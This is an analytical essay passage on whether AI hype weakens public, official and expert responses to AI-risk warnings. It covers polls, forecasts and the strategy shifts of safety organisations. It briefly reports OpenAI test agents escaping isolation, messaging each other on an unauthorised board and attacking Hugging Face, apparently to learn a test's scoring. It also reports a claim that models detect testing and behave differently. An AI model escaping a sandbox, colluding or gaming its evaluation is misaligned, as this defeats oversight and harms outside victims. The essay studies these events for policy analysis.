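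When Hubinger said that Anthropic has no adequate plan, he undermined its image as the careful AI company and risked annoying his employer. But he also leads research that would become more important, and probably better funded, if everyone agreed with him. Specialists in most fields think their own problem deserves more attention, and they are usually sincere. People who fear AI are also more likely to apply for jobs in alignment, so the fact that many of Hubinger's colleagues share his view is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

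In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Signing requires little of any one person, but the policy could reduce the value of any shares the signers own. Their support for it is easier to explain if many of them are worried than if they are all helping to sell AI.

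Their sincerity doesn't make the numbers reliable. Kantrowitz describes percentages like Hubinger's as guesswork that looks like mathematics, and there is no record of past extinctions from which to calculate them. Jones complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity and no evidence that it would. Jones is mostly right about the prediction. But outsiders can investigate some of what Coxon said, including his references to the recent break-ins and his claim that models now routinely detect when people are testing them. If that claim is correct, a model could behave well in a safety test and differently afterwards, which would matter even to someone who thinks the extinction prediction is absurd.

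Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Customers could believe all of this and still have no reason to stop using the current version of Claude, though governments that believe it should want to know how much of the next version's development Anthropic has handed over to Claude.

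## Have the public, officials and experts stopped listening?

In the three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, at least four polling organisations asked Americans about the danger from AI. Most people were worried, which suggests that years of hype had not taught them to ignore warnings. However, most also said that they didn't trust the people who run AI companies.

### What Americans told pollsters

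The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports one of the surveys, which Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes another, by CBS and YouGov. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the university's own. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a later poll, from October, by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a Chicago research organisation.

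| Pollster | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 US adults online | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 US adults | Pace of AI development | Most would slow it down but not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 US adults online | Whether a slowdown would be good | 55% good, 13% bad |
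| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October, US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents also worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same percentage thought the United States should prioritize developing AI safely over staying ahead of other countries, while 23% thought staying ahead was more important.

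Some news reports made the results sound stronger than they were. *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, an article on the Polish news site Interia, reports that 63% of Americans in the Politico poll see a serious threat to humanity, but that total includes the 26% who chose "moderate". The two stronger answers got 37% between them, while 15% thought the risk very low and 7% saw none. Even 37% is a large share, which suggests that many people have not stopped listening.

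Politico also polled Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that over half the adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk. Pausing AI development was the most popular answer, with support ranging from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. The article calls this a majority, but support fell short of one in most of these countries.

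Support for a pause depends on what other options a poll offers. Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already good enough and continuing it for further benefits. Among Americans, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue would probably accept a slowdown.

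### Distrust of the speaker, belief in the danger

Quinnipiac also asked the same people how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. It found that 45% had no trust in them at all and 29% had "not so much", a total of 74%. The other 26% could account for only part of the 73% who were worried about human survival, so at least 47% of respondents must have both distrusted the leaders and worried about survival.

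Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless or greedy has reason both to doubt what they say and to fear what they are building. Distrust could therefore raise concern about AI even as it lowers the weight people give to a company's warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. People who think a danger may be real but don't trust the companies to describe it could sensibly support such a requirement.

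About three in five Britons also have an unfavourable view of AI companies, according to Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*.

Nobody seems to have polled the public directly on whether the warnings are sincere. The nearest question comes from a May survey of 2,064 American adults, in which CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies are trying to achieve when they encourage people to use AI. Of those who answered, 78% said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 78% said they wanted to replace workers. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% thought they wanted to make people's tasks easier.

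The answers show that people think AI companies have several motives at once, but not how people interpret the warnings. A respondent who thinks a company wants power might suspect it of exaggerating the danger to get favorable rules, or of understating it to avoid rules altogether. Pollsters could separate these views by asking whether the heads of AI companies exaggerate the danger, understate it or describe it as they see it.

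### Concern since 2023

A cry-wolf effect among the public should show up as falling concern, but YouGov found no overall fall between 2023 and 2026. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals became much more worried even though, in the meantime, OpenAI had oversold GPT-5, its staff had withdrawn the Erdős claim, and no catastrophe had followed the warnings of 2023.

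Conservatives are harder to interpret. AI became far more capable over those three years, so people who were paying attention might well have become more worried, as liberals did. Politics is a likelier explanation for the difference than too many false alarms, since liberals heard the same ones. Trump calls the fears a hoax, according to Interia, and many conservatives may take their view from him.

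*Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup's report on its surveys with Bentley University, has figures that look more like a cry-wolf effect. The share of Americans who thought that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, a period in which the disasters that people had warned of in 2023 didn't happen. But trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved over the same period, so people may simply have been getting used to the technology. By 2026, the share who thought AI does more harm than good had risen again to 39%.

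Gallup's figures for young adults also count against the idea that distrust leads people to dismiss AI warnings. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%. Over the same year, the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%, the largest rise of any age group.

The warnings of September 2026 don't seem to have moved general opinion much. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose only from 36% in August to 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm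 them* (2026). At the end of September, that share was 53%.

People may have discounted the new warnings. But a question about day-to-day life is a poor way to detect the effect of a warning about extinction, and none of the pollsters who asked about human survival in September had published August results for the same question.

The public could also worry a great deal about AI and still be slow to notice a jump in its capabilities. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. The share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. These changes are small given how much AI improved over those three years, and Americans still thought that AI did worse than people on every task Gallup asked about in both years.

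### Worry without urgency

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or one in four of all voters surveyed, did not name AI.

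Some of them probably don't believe it the way they believe their rent will go up. It's easy to tell a pollster that humanity is likely to die out, and if 17% of Americans really thought this almost certain, far more of them would presumably be doing something about it. Sceptics can fairly object that polls like Politico's overstate how seriously people take the danger.

But there could be other explanations. Voters could name only two issues, and most can do little about AI however much they fear it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that people can't connect extinction to their own lives, which would make it a low priority even for those who had never heard a false alarm. Jain's figures also predate the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings, so the 6% may be out of date.

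Almost one in four British adults told the polling firm Opinium in September that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, the combined figure was about a third. People don't report their own habits very reliably, and the companies' usage records would be better evidence. Using a chatbot less does almost nothing to prevent the disaster people are being warned about, but it is one of the few responses open to an ordinary person. The poll also counts somewhat against the idea that the warnings are good for sales.

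### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that somebody had attacked its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had got out of a supposedly sealed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities.

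On 26 August, OpenAI published its report alongside investigations by METR and by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

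The public didn't have to rely on OpenAI's word. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and as the victim it had little reason to promote the attacker's skills. Outside researchers then examined the agents' actions. They must have depended heavily on OpenAI's records, since OpenAI ran the agents, so their reports are less independent than a test they had designed themselves. But a company inventing a scare to sell its product would be unlikely to choose one with a named victim who could contradict it.

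Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, happened to be running focus groups about AI risk while the story was coming out. In these *dial tests*, participants turned a dial up or down to show how they felt about a script as they listened. Engagious tested the scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, first on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the results.

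The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, and the new script had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concludes that they had seen the danger as conjecture and now saw it as something that had happened.

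The effect may not be entirely due to the new story, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. The August version included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. It doesn't name a sponsor either, but it calls the optimistic script the "opposition", so whoever paid for the work presumably hoped the safety script would win.

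The July results also don't show that conservatives had stopped listening because of earlier false alarms. They may have disliked the three men, suspected their motives, or wanted evidence. To find out whether a bad record made the difference, Engagious would have had to tell only some groups about failed predictions. The independent reports can't have influenced the participants, because METR and Redwood published them six days after the last session. The participants were reacting to an event that both the victim and the company responsible had acknowledged.

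People can also read too much into a real incident. After hearing about the break-in, participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to METR, the agents attacked another company to get information about a scoring system. That attack is worrying, but it isn't evidence that AI systems want to kill anyone.

Some rules could win support without warnings of catastrophe. In July, participants favoured six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Participants were much harder to convince of AI's benefits. The claims that sounded most like hype in these groups were the optimistic script's promises of rapid improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe many of them.

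### Officials who dismissed the alarm and officials who acted

Trump has been the most prominent official to dismiss the warnings. Besides calling the fears a hoax, he said in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). He also rejected banning superintelligence because he said America should lead the AI race, The Blaze reports. Only the hoax remark addresses whether the danger exists. A president could accept every warning and still refuse to slow down because he feared losing to China more.

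On 29 September, Trump nevertheless signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". On the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI. He gave up very little by signing, so his signature is weak evidence that he had come to believe the warnings. He may have been responding to voters who believed them.

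His government had gone a little further. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel would be useful only if serious incidents could happen.

Unlike Newport, two political leaders treated the inside knowledge of those giving the warnings as a reason to listen. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen joined the calls for a pause, arguing that if the people developing the technology are clear about it, Europe should be too, according to Digi24. UN secretary-general António Guterres said that nobody should ignore such concerns, especially from people at the front line of AI development.

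Their actions were more limited. Von der Leyen invited the leading companies to discuss how the European Union might support their efforts. Two months earlier, the EU had postponed its rules on high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to make international cooperation on AI central to the country's G20 presidency.

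In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and urged Trump to agree to a pause with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, agreed that talks with Xi mattered as much as Reagan's with Gorbachev, but wanted to begin with sanctions to cut China off from American chips. Sanders and Bannon disagree about almost everything else, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain their alarm. But the House of Representatives was in recess until November, which left little chance of a quick law.

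Hype may have contributed to the inaction in Washington. At least one influential person, Sacks, had used the disappointment over GPT-5 to argue against the "doomers". But fear of China and an empty House would have held up legislation even if every official had believed the warnings.

### What experts failed to expect

Experts might respond to hype by expecting too little progress, even if they still worry about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, collects predictions from AI specialists and from "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. On one hard coding benchmark, the median forecast for 2026 was 14%, but a model has scored 33%. The institute adds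 a caveat about the sets of problems involved, and a score on one set may not be a fair test of a forecast about another.

If the comparison holds, a model achieved more than double the forecast. That would be a serious error for anyone planning around the forecast, but it isn't evidence that hype caused the error, because the institute didn't compare experts who had heard more overclaims with experts who had heard fewer.

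An expert's forecast could be too low even if no company had ever exaggerated. She might have extended the trend in past scores, only for progress to speed up. She might have chosen a cautious number because a bold forecast that fails is more embarrassing than a timid one. Or she might have known that earlier models did badly on this kind of problem, and not have heard about a new training method. The median also hides disagreement, since half of the experts forecast 14% or higher.

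Hype could even have made the forecasts more accurate. An expert who expected 10% might have raised her estimate to 14% after hearing companies promise much more. To blame the error on cynicism, researchers would need to find that experts underestimated progress more on the abilities that companies advertise than on those they don't, which a single coding benchmark can't show.

Low forecasts of test scores also don't mean that experts have dismissed the danger. Most of the AI researchers in the survey Alexander cites took the possibility of extinction seriously. An expert can expect AI to arrive slowly and still think it could be catastrophic.

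## Does hype push AI safety strategists to change course too early?

Some people who work on AI safety are more worried that their colleagues will believe a false warning than that they will dismiss a real one. Those colleagues hear from AI companies, the press and one another that AGI is imminent. If they drop long-term projects because they expect AGI in three years, and it takes twenty, they may no longer have the staff, money and credibility they need when it arrives.

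### Are safety people too ready to believe?

*The AI Timelines Scam*, a 2019 essay by Jessica Taylor, made an early version of this complaint. Taylor is a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. She argued that predicting that AI is near attracts more money, because a project looks more valuable if it could succeed within a few years. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later gave the project a very large grant. She also described an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, in case they helped someone to build it, so outsiders couldn't disprove the claim.

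Taylor identified a real incentive, but we can't tell from it how wrong the forecasts are. Despite that incentive, Ajeya Cotra, a prominent forecaster in the same community, chose a late date. In 2020, while at the funder Open Philanthropy, she estimated that AI would transform the world by about 2050. Two years later she moved her estimate about a decade earlier. Some of her critics now say her first estimate made people complacent.

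*Against Credulous AI Hype*, an April 2026 post on a forum for effective altruism, says that people in the movement treat company advertising as fact. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good, and it supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. The post's main example is a write-up of Claude Mythos Preview by Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Wiblin reported that Anthropic's previous model could turn a Firefox bug into a working attack 1% of the time and Mythos Preview 72% of the time. He left out that the attacks nearly always relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. Without those two bugs, Mythos Preview fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

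This criticism is fair, because a reader who knew only the 72% figure would greatly overestimate what the model could do to an up-to-date browser. But even 4.4% is well above the 1% the older model achieved with both bugs available, so Wiblin exaggerated the practical danger more than the improvement.

He also wrote that Anthropic had an unreleased model that would probably push its annualised revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The post calls this "pure marketing for potential investors". A commenter replied that revenue had just gone from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, so Wiblin was only assuming that the trend would continue. By the end of July, with a Mythos model on general sale, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). That is fast growth, but Wiblin's forecast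 looks too high so far.

In the most detailed reply, a commenter accused the post of checking optimistic claims more strictly than sceptical ones. The post called AISLE's experiment with small models "independent" and left out its limits. It also cited studies of the "fundamental limitations" of language models, but the commenter pointed out that prominent researchers have confidently made such arguments since these models first appeared, without a great track record. Another commenter thought the movement's worst lapse came much earlier, when people in effective altruism generally believed Altman and Elon Musk when they said they were founding OpenAI to do philanthropic research.

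Some participants changed their minds as evidence came in. A software engineer who had defended the post kept bringing new results to the discussion, including Cloudflare's report that other models found many of the same bugs but stopped before building a complete attack. He conceded that he had overstated his case, and by the end he was worried about the money in his bank account. These readers were not just repeating press releases, though a single discussion can't show how the whole movement thinks.

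### If AGI takes longer than people were told

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI policy at the University of Cambridge, raised a different problem in 2023. Experts and company heads had just persuaded world leaders to take the risk of extinction seriously, and he feared they had been "too successful too soon". He thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away. If so, he wrote, people in 2028 would remember that everyone had once agreed AI was going to make humanity extinct, and would find that silly. Leaders would then be least willing to hear more warnings at about the time the real danger began.

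A reader replied that if AI transforms the world in 20 or 30 years, it will already be doing impressive things in ten, so few people will think the warnings of 2023 were foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Someone else objected that impressive AI could make matters worse, because people would enjoy the benefits, see none of the predicted catastrophes, and conclude that the "doomers" had tried to delay something wonderful.

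Events have given each of them some support. Sacks used the GPT-5 launch to argue almost exactly what the objector had predicted. But the polls from September 2026 fit the first reply better, since most Americans were still worried after three years without a catastrophe. Ó hÉigeartaigh's main advice was to tell people plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, that it may well take more than a decade, and that the work has to start now anyway. Following this advice makes warnings somewhat less urgent but has very few other drawbacks.

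*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety discuss their work, proposes that if the situation in January 2028 still feels much as it did in 2025, the community should "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom". The post compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction investors give in advance to sell shares if the price falls to a set level, because they know they will be tempted to hold on. It argues that the community has tried to frighten people into action for about two decades, with unclear results. It says fear may suit people in a burning house, but will only exhaust people in a house that is slowly sinking into quicksand. The post also suggests that early trauma draws some people to stories of doom, but offers no evidence beyond its author's impressions.

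In the discussion below *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong test. He said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. An uneventful 2028 would therefore be only weak evidence against perhaps 80% of the forecasts on record. The post's author hadn't known this because they had mostly heard people worry about the next few years.

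That misunderstanding matters more than the choice of year. Someone who had belonged to the community since 2011 thought that most of its members expected AGI almost immediately, so outsiders can hardly be expected to know better. Habryka agreed that forecasts of AGI arriving soon get too much of the attention. He thought there was a decent reason for this, since only the worlds where AGI comes soon require action now, but he still expected many people to conclude that the community had confidently predicted early dates. Another commenter doubted that this reason explained the attention, arguing that such forecasts spread because they are exciting and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if excitement produced the right amount of emphasis.

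The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, co-author Lifland says the timeline was close to lead author Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, though any one detailed story is unlikely to come true. Yudkowsky thought the title gave up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained in time, and that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better in hindsight. A year in a title is easy to remember and disprove, and readers can easily miss the website's explanation that 2027 was only one plausible date.

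Other people objected to the advice to relax later. One commenter thought that sprinting now and resting in 2028 was "exactly the wrong policy", because people should save their energy for when AGI is close. Another said he would work about as hard if he expected AGI five years sooner or fifteen years later. A change in the forecast gives people like him no reason to pivot.

### Why 80,000 Hours and MIRI pivoted

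Two safety organisations have published the reasons for their pivots. 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good with their careers, announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so its work changed more than its priorities. It planned to do little or no new research on careers outside AI, but to keep its existing articles online and continue advertising some non-AI jobs.

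In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) said that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It cited four sources: the combined forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus, Epoch's analysis of what might limit the growth of AI, the views of insiders at top AI companies, and a review of the arguments on both sides by the research group Convergence Analysis. Measured trends and outside forecasts played a large part in the decision, but so did the views of people with something to gain from being believed. The sources also overlap, because people who forecast on Metaculus or review the arguments read what company insiders say. No single announcement or incident seems to have prompted the pivot, and a staff member wrote that the organisation had been discussing it for more than a year.

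80,000 Hours has since moved its AGI forecast later but kept its strategic shift towards AGI. According to a note in the current version of its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the wording was "AGI by 2030" until January 2026 and is now "within the next decade". The organisation thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period a probability above 50%.

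This need not mean that the date was never the real reason, as a sceptic could argue, because career advice takes years to have an effect. Someone who retrained in 2025 might have just started a first job in AI safety by 2027, and would be far more useful if AGI came in 2033. A somewhat later date may therefore make advice about AI careers more valuable. But it weakens the case for the other half of the decision, to stop researching careers outside AI, because the organisation justified its focus partly by the need to act within a short window.

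Critics of the pivot were mostly worried about what it would displace. One commenter, who works on AI full-time, thought an organisation that attracts people by appealing to a general wish to do good shouldn't commit entirely to one cause. About 30% of effective altruists in a survey had said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause.

Another reader, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to its earlier strategy if investment in AI fell below a stated amount or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had admitted that it was "taking a bet" and said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it gave no such figures. It also set a reasonably high threshold for changing course again. Its forecast has since moved by several years, with no published test of whether that is enough to justify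 a change, so untanglerfish's suggestion looks better now than it did in 2025.

MIRI changed course for different reasons. After about two decades of work on the theory of how to align AI, it made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. MIRI (2024) explains that it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent extinction. It had also come to think that governments might act, because the release of ChatGPT had made many groups more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeats both points and describes the new aim as an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI for a very long time.

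The publicity around the launch of ChatGPT clearly influenced MIRI. MIRI was responding to the publicity's effect on politics, and didn't describe the launch as proof that AGI was near. That response can be sensible even if half of the publicity is exaggerated, because an organisation that wants a treaty has good reason to speak when politicians are listening.

MIRI could still have mistimed its pivot from technical research to politics. One commenter predicted that it would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Another pointed out that MIRI had recruited its staff for their technical knowledge. The pivot is also harder to reverse than a change in what 80,000 Hours publishes, because MIRI couldn't quickly rebuild its research team if politicians lost interest.

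### Which way have the forecasts moved?

If hype were driving expectations among strategists, forecasts of AGI should have come steadily closer as the companies' claims grew louder. They haven't all done so:

| Forecast | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029, given around the end of 2025 | Mid-2028, given in April 2026 |
| Automated coder (Lifland) | Early 2032, given around the end of 2025 | Mid-2030, given in April 2026 |
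| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus) | January 2027, shown in mid-2025 | August 2028, shown in July 2026 |
| AGI (80,000 Hours) | By 2030 plausible, in 2025 | More likely 2030–2035 than before 2030, in 2026 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They define an *automated coder* as an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

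The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved later before they moved earlier. In mid-2025 an author of the scenario wrote on LessWrong that he had honestly believed its timeline, but that his own forecasts had since lengthened by about a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the group's forecasts earlier. A LessWrong reader observed that the new dates lay between the original ones and those given a few months before the update.

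Most of the reasons the two forecasters gave in April 2026 were measurements. METR had revised its tests and added new models. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing faster than the forecasters had assumed, so they cut their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Anthropic's coding product had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

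Two other reasons rested on softer evidence. Kokotajlo had previously thought that an automated coder would need to handle tasks of about three years with 80% reliability, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to company researchers who said that AI would soon automate AI research. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected this by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so it must count slightly in favour that some do. This is a sound way to use sources with a stake in the claim, provided that the weight stays small.

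Company statements matter more in the August 2026 update, in which the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. It now prefers to forecast from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and assume this difference doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. The difference then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

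The length of the wait depends heavily on the starting figure. Anthropic's staff estimated in an internal survey that AI made them four times as fast, and starting from 4 shortens the wait to about 13 months. METR found in an experiment that AI made people only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 makes the wait about 44 months.

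The forecasters accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their speed-up. They argue that this hardly affects the growth rate unless the bias is growing too, and they point out that the staff's estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a different kind of average, so some of the rise may come from the change in method. Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time is longer than the surveys imply, which allows for part of this.

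The group also forecasts from METR's results and from AI companies' revenue, and was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. It admits its members may have unconsciously chosen figures that confirmed what they already believed. Hype could most obviously affect the forecast through revenue, because it may sell subscriptions. Revenue is a better guide when customers keep paying after trying the product.

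To its credit, the group also compares *AI 2027*'s predictions with events. In August it judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from roughly 65% in April, though it had changed which predictions it counted. The scenario's biggest error was predicting that public attention to AI would grow much more than it did. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which had not happened as far as the group could tell. The group has also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but if companies or governments slow down, a missed date alone won't show whether the forecast was wrong.

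Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI moved the other way, slipping about 19 months later in little more than a year. That period included the GPT-5 launch and the warning about Claude Mythos Preview, so publicity can't have been the main influence, or the date should have moved earlier. However, the question asks for a single system that passes a fixed list of tests, including a Turing test and an old video game. The date can therefore slip just because nobody has run the tests, even while AI advances quickly.

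Hype may still influence forecasters despite this evidence. Years of publicity may have made their initial dates too early. A better test would compare forecasts from the days before and after an announcement made without outside measurements. Hype is influencing the forecasts if they jump after the announcement and then drift back once independent results appear.

### Pivot now or wait for a check?

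The director of a safety organisation has to decide how to respond to forecasts and announcements. Suppose a company announces a capability jump, and her estimate of the probability that it is real rises to 25%, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. If she pivots and the jump isn't real, the organisation loses 10 units of useful work. If the jump is real and she never pivots, it loses 40.

Pivoting now has an expected loss of 7.5, because there is a 75% chance of losing 10. Never pivoting has an expected loss of 10, because there is a 25% chance of losing 40. If these were her only choices, she should pivot, even though the announcement is probably false.

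She could also wait for an independent check that detects 80% of real jumps and wrongly reports one 5% of the time. Suppose that if the jump is real and she pivots after the check, the delay costs 4. The expected loss from waiting has three parts:

- The jump is real and the check finds it: 0.25 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.8
- The jump is real and the check misses it: 0.25 × 0.2 × 40 = 2.0
- The jump isn't real but the check reports one: 0.75 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.375

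The total expected loss from waiting is about 3.2, less than half the expected loss from pivoting at once. Waiting remains the best choice until the loss from delay reaches about 26, well over half the loss from missing the jump completely. People who feel they must act on this week's announcement often tacitly assume that a few weeks' delay would be nearly as bad as never acting.

The figures are invented, but they show that waiting loses its advantage if a pivot is easy to undo. If the loss from an unneeded pivot is less than about 4, instead of 10, the director should pivot at once and go back if the check is negative. This applies to an organisation that has only changed the topic of its next conference, but not to one that has dismissed its biologists.

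Delay does more harm when progress is fast. If models improve every few months, a check that takes half a year may describe a system that nobody still uses. An inaccurate check is also much less useful. If it found only half of the real jumps and wrongly reported a jump 20% of the time, the expected loss from waiting would be 7.0, hardly better than pivoting immediately.

If no check is coming, her decision depends on how much she trusts the announcement. Under these assumptions, pivoting is worthwhile above a probability of 20%. A director who puts the probability at 25% should pivot, while one who discounted the announcement entirely and stayed at 10% should not. Taylor's secretive organisation left its audience with no check to wait for, and so does any forecast of AGI that rests on a company's private results.

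The reputational damage that worries Ó hÉigeartaigh should be counted in the loss from an unneeded pivot. If a mistaken public pivot would also damage the organisation's reputation, that loss might be 20 instead of 10. Pivoting now would then have an expected loss of 15, which is worse than never pivoting. A quiet change of research plans doesn't carry this extra loss, so the strategist can reasonably demand more evidence before telling the world that AGI is near than before preparing for it.

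People who think AI could cause extinction will object that 40 is far too low for the loss from missing a real jump. A commenter on the sceptical post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* accepts that effective altruists overestimate how near AGI is and will lose some credibility, but thinks that even a 10% chance is more than enough to justify their work. The post cites a survey in which 76% of experts thought it unlikely that current methods would lead to AGI, but most of them could still believe that the chance is above 10%. In the example, a 10% chance that the jump is real would justify pivoting at once if the loss from missing it were greater than 90. It wouldn't justify skipping a quick check, because waiting usually causes only a small part of that loss.

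### Starting with a small move

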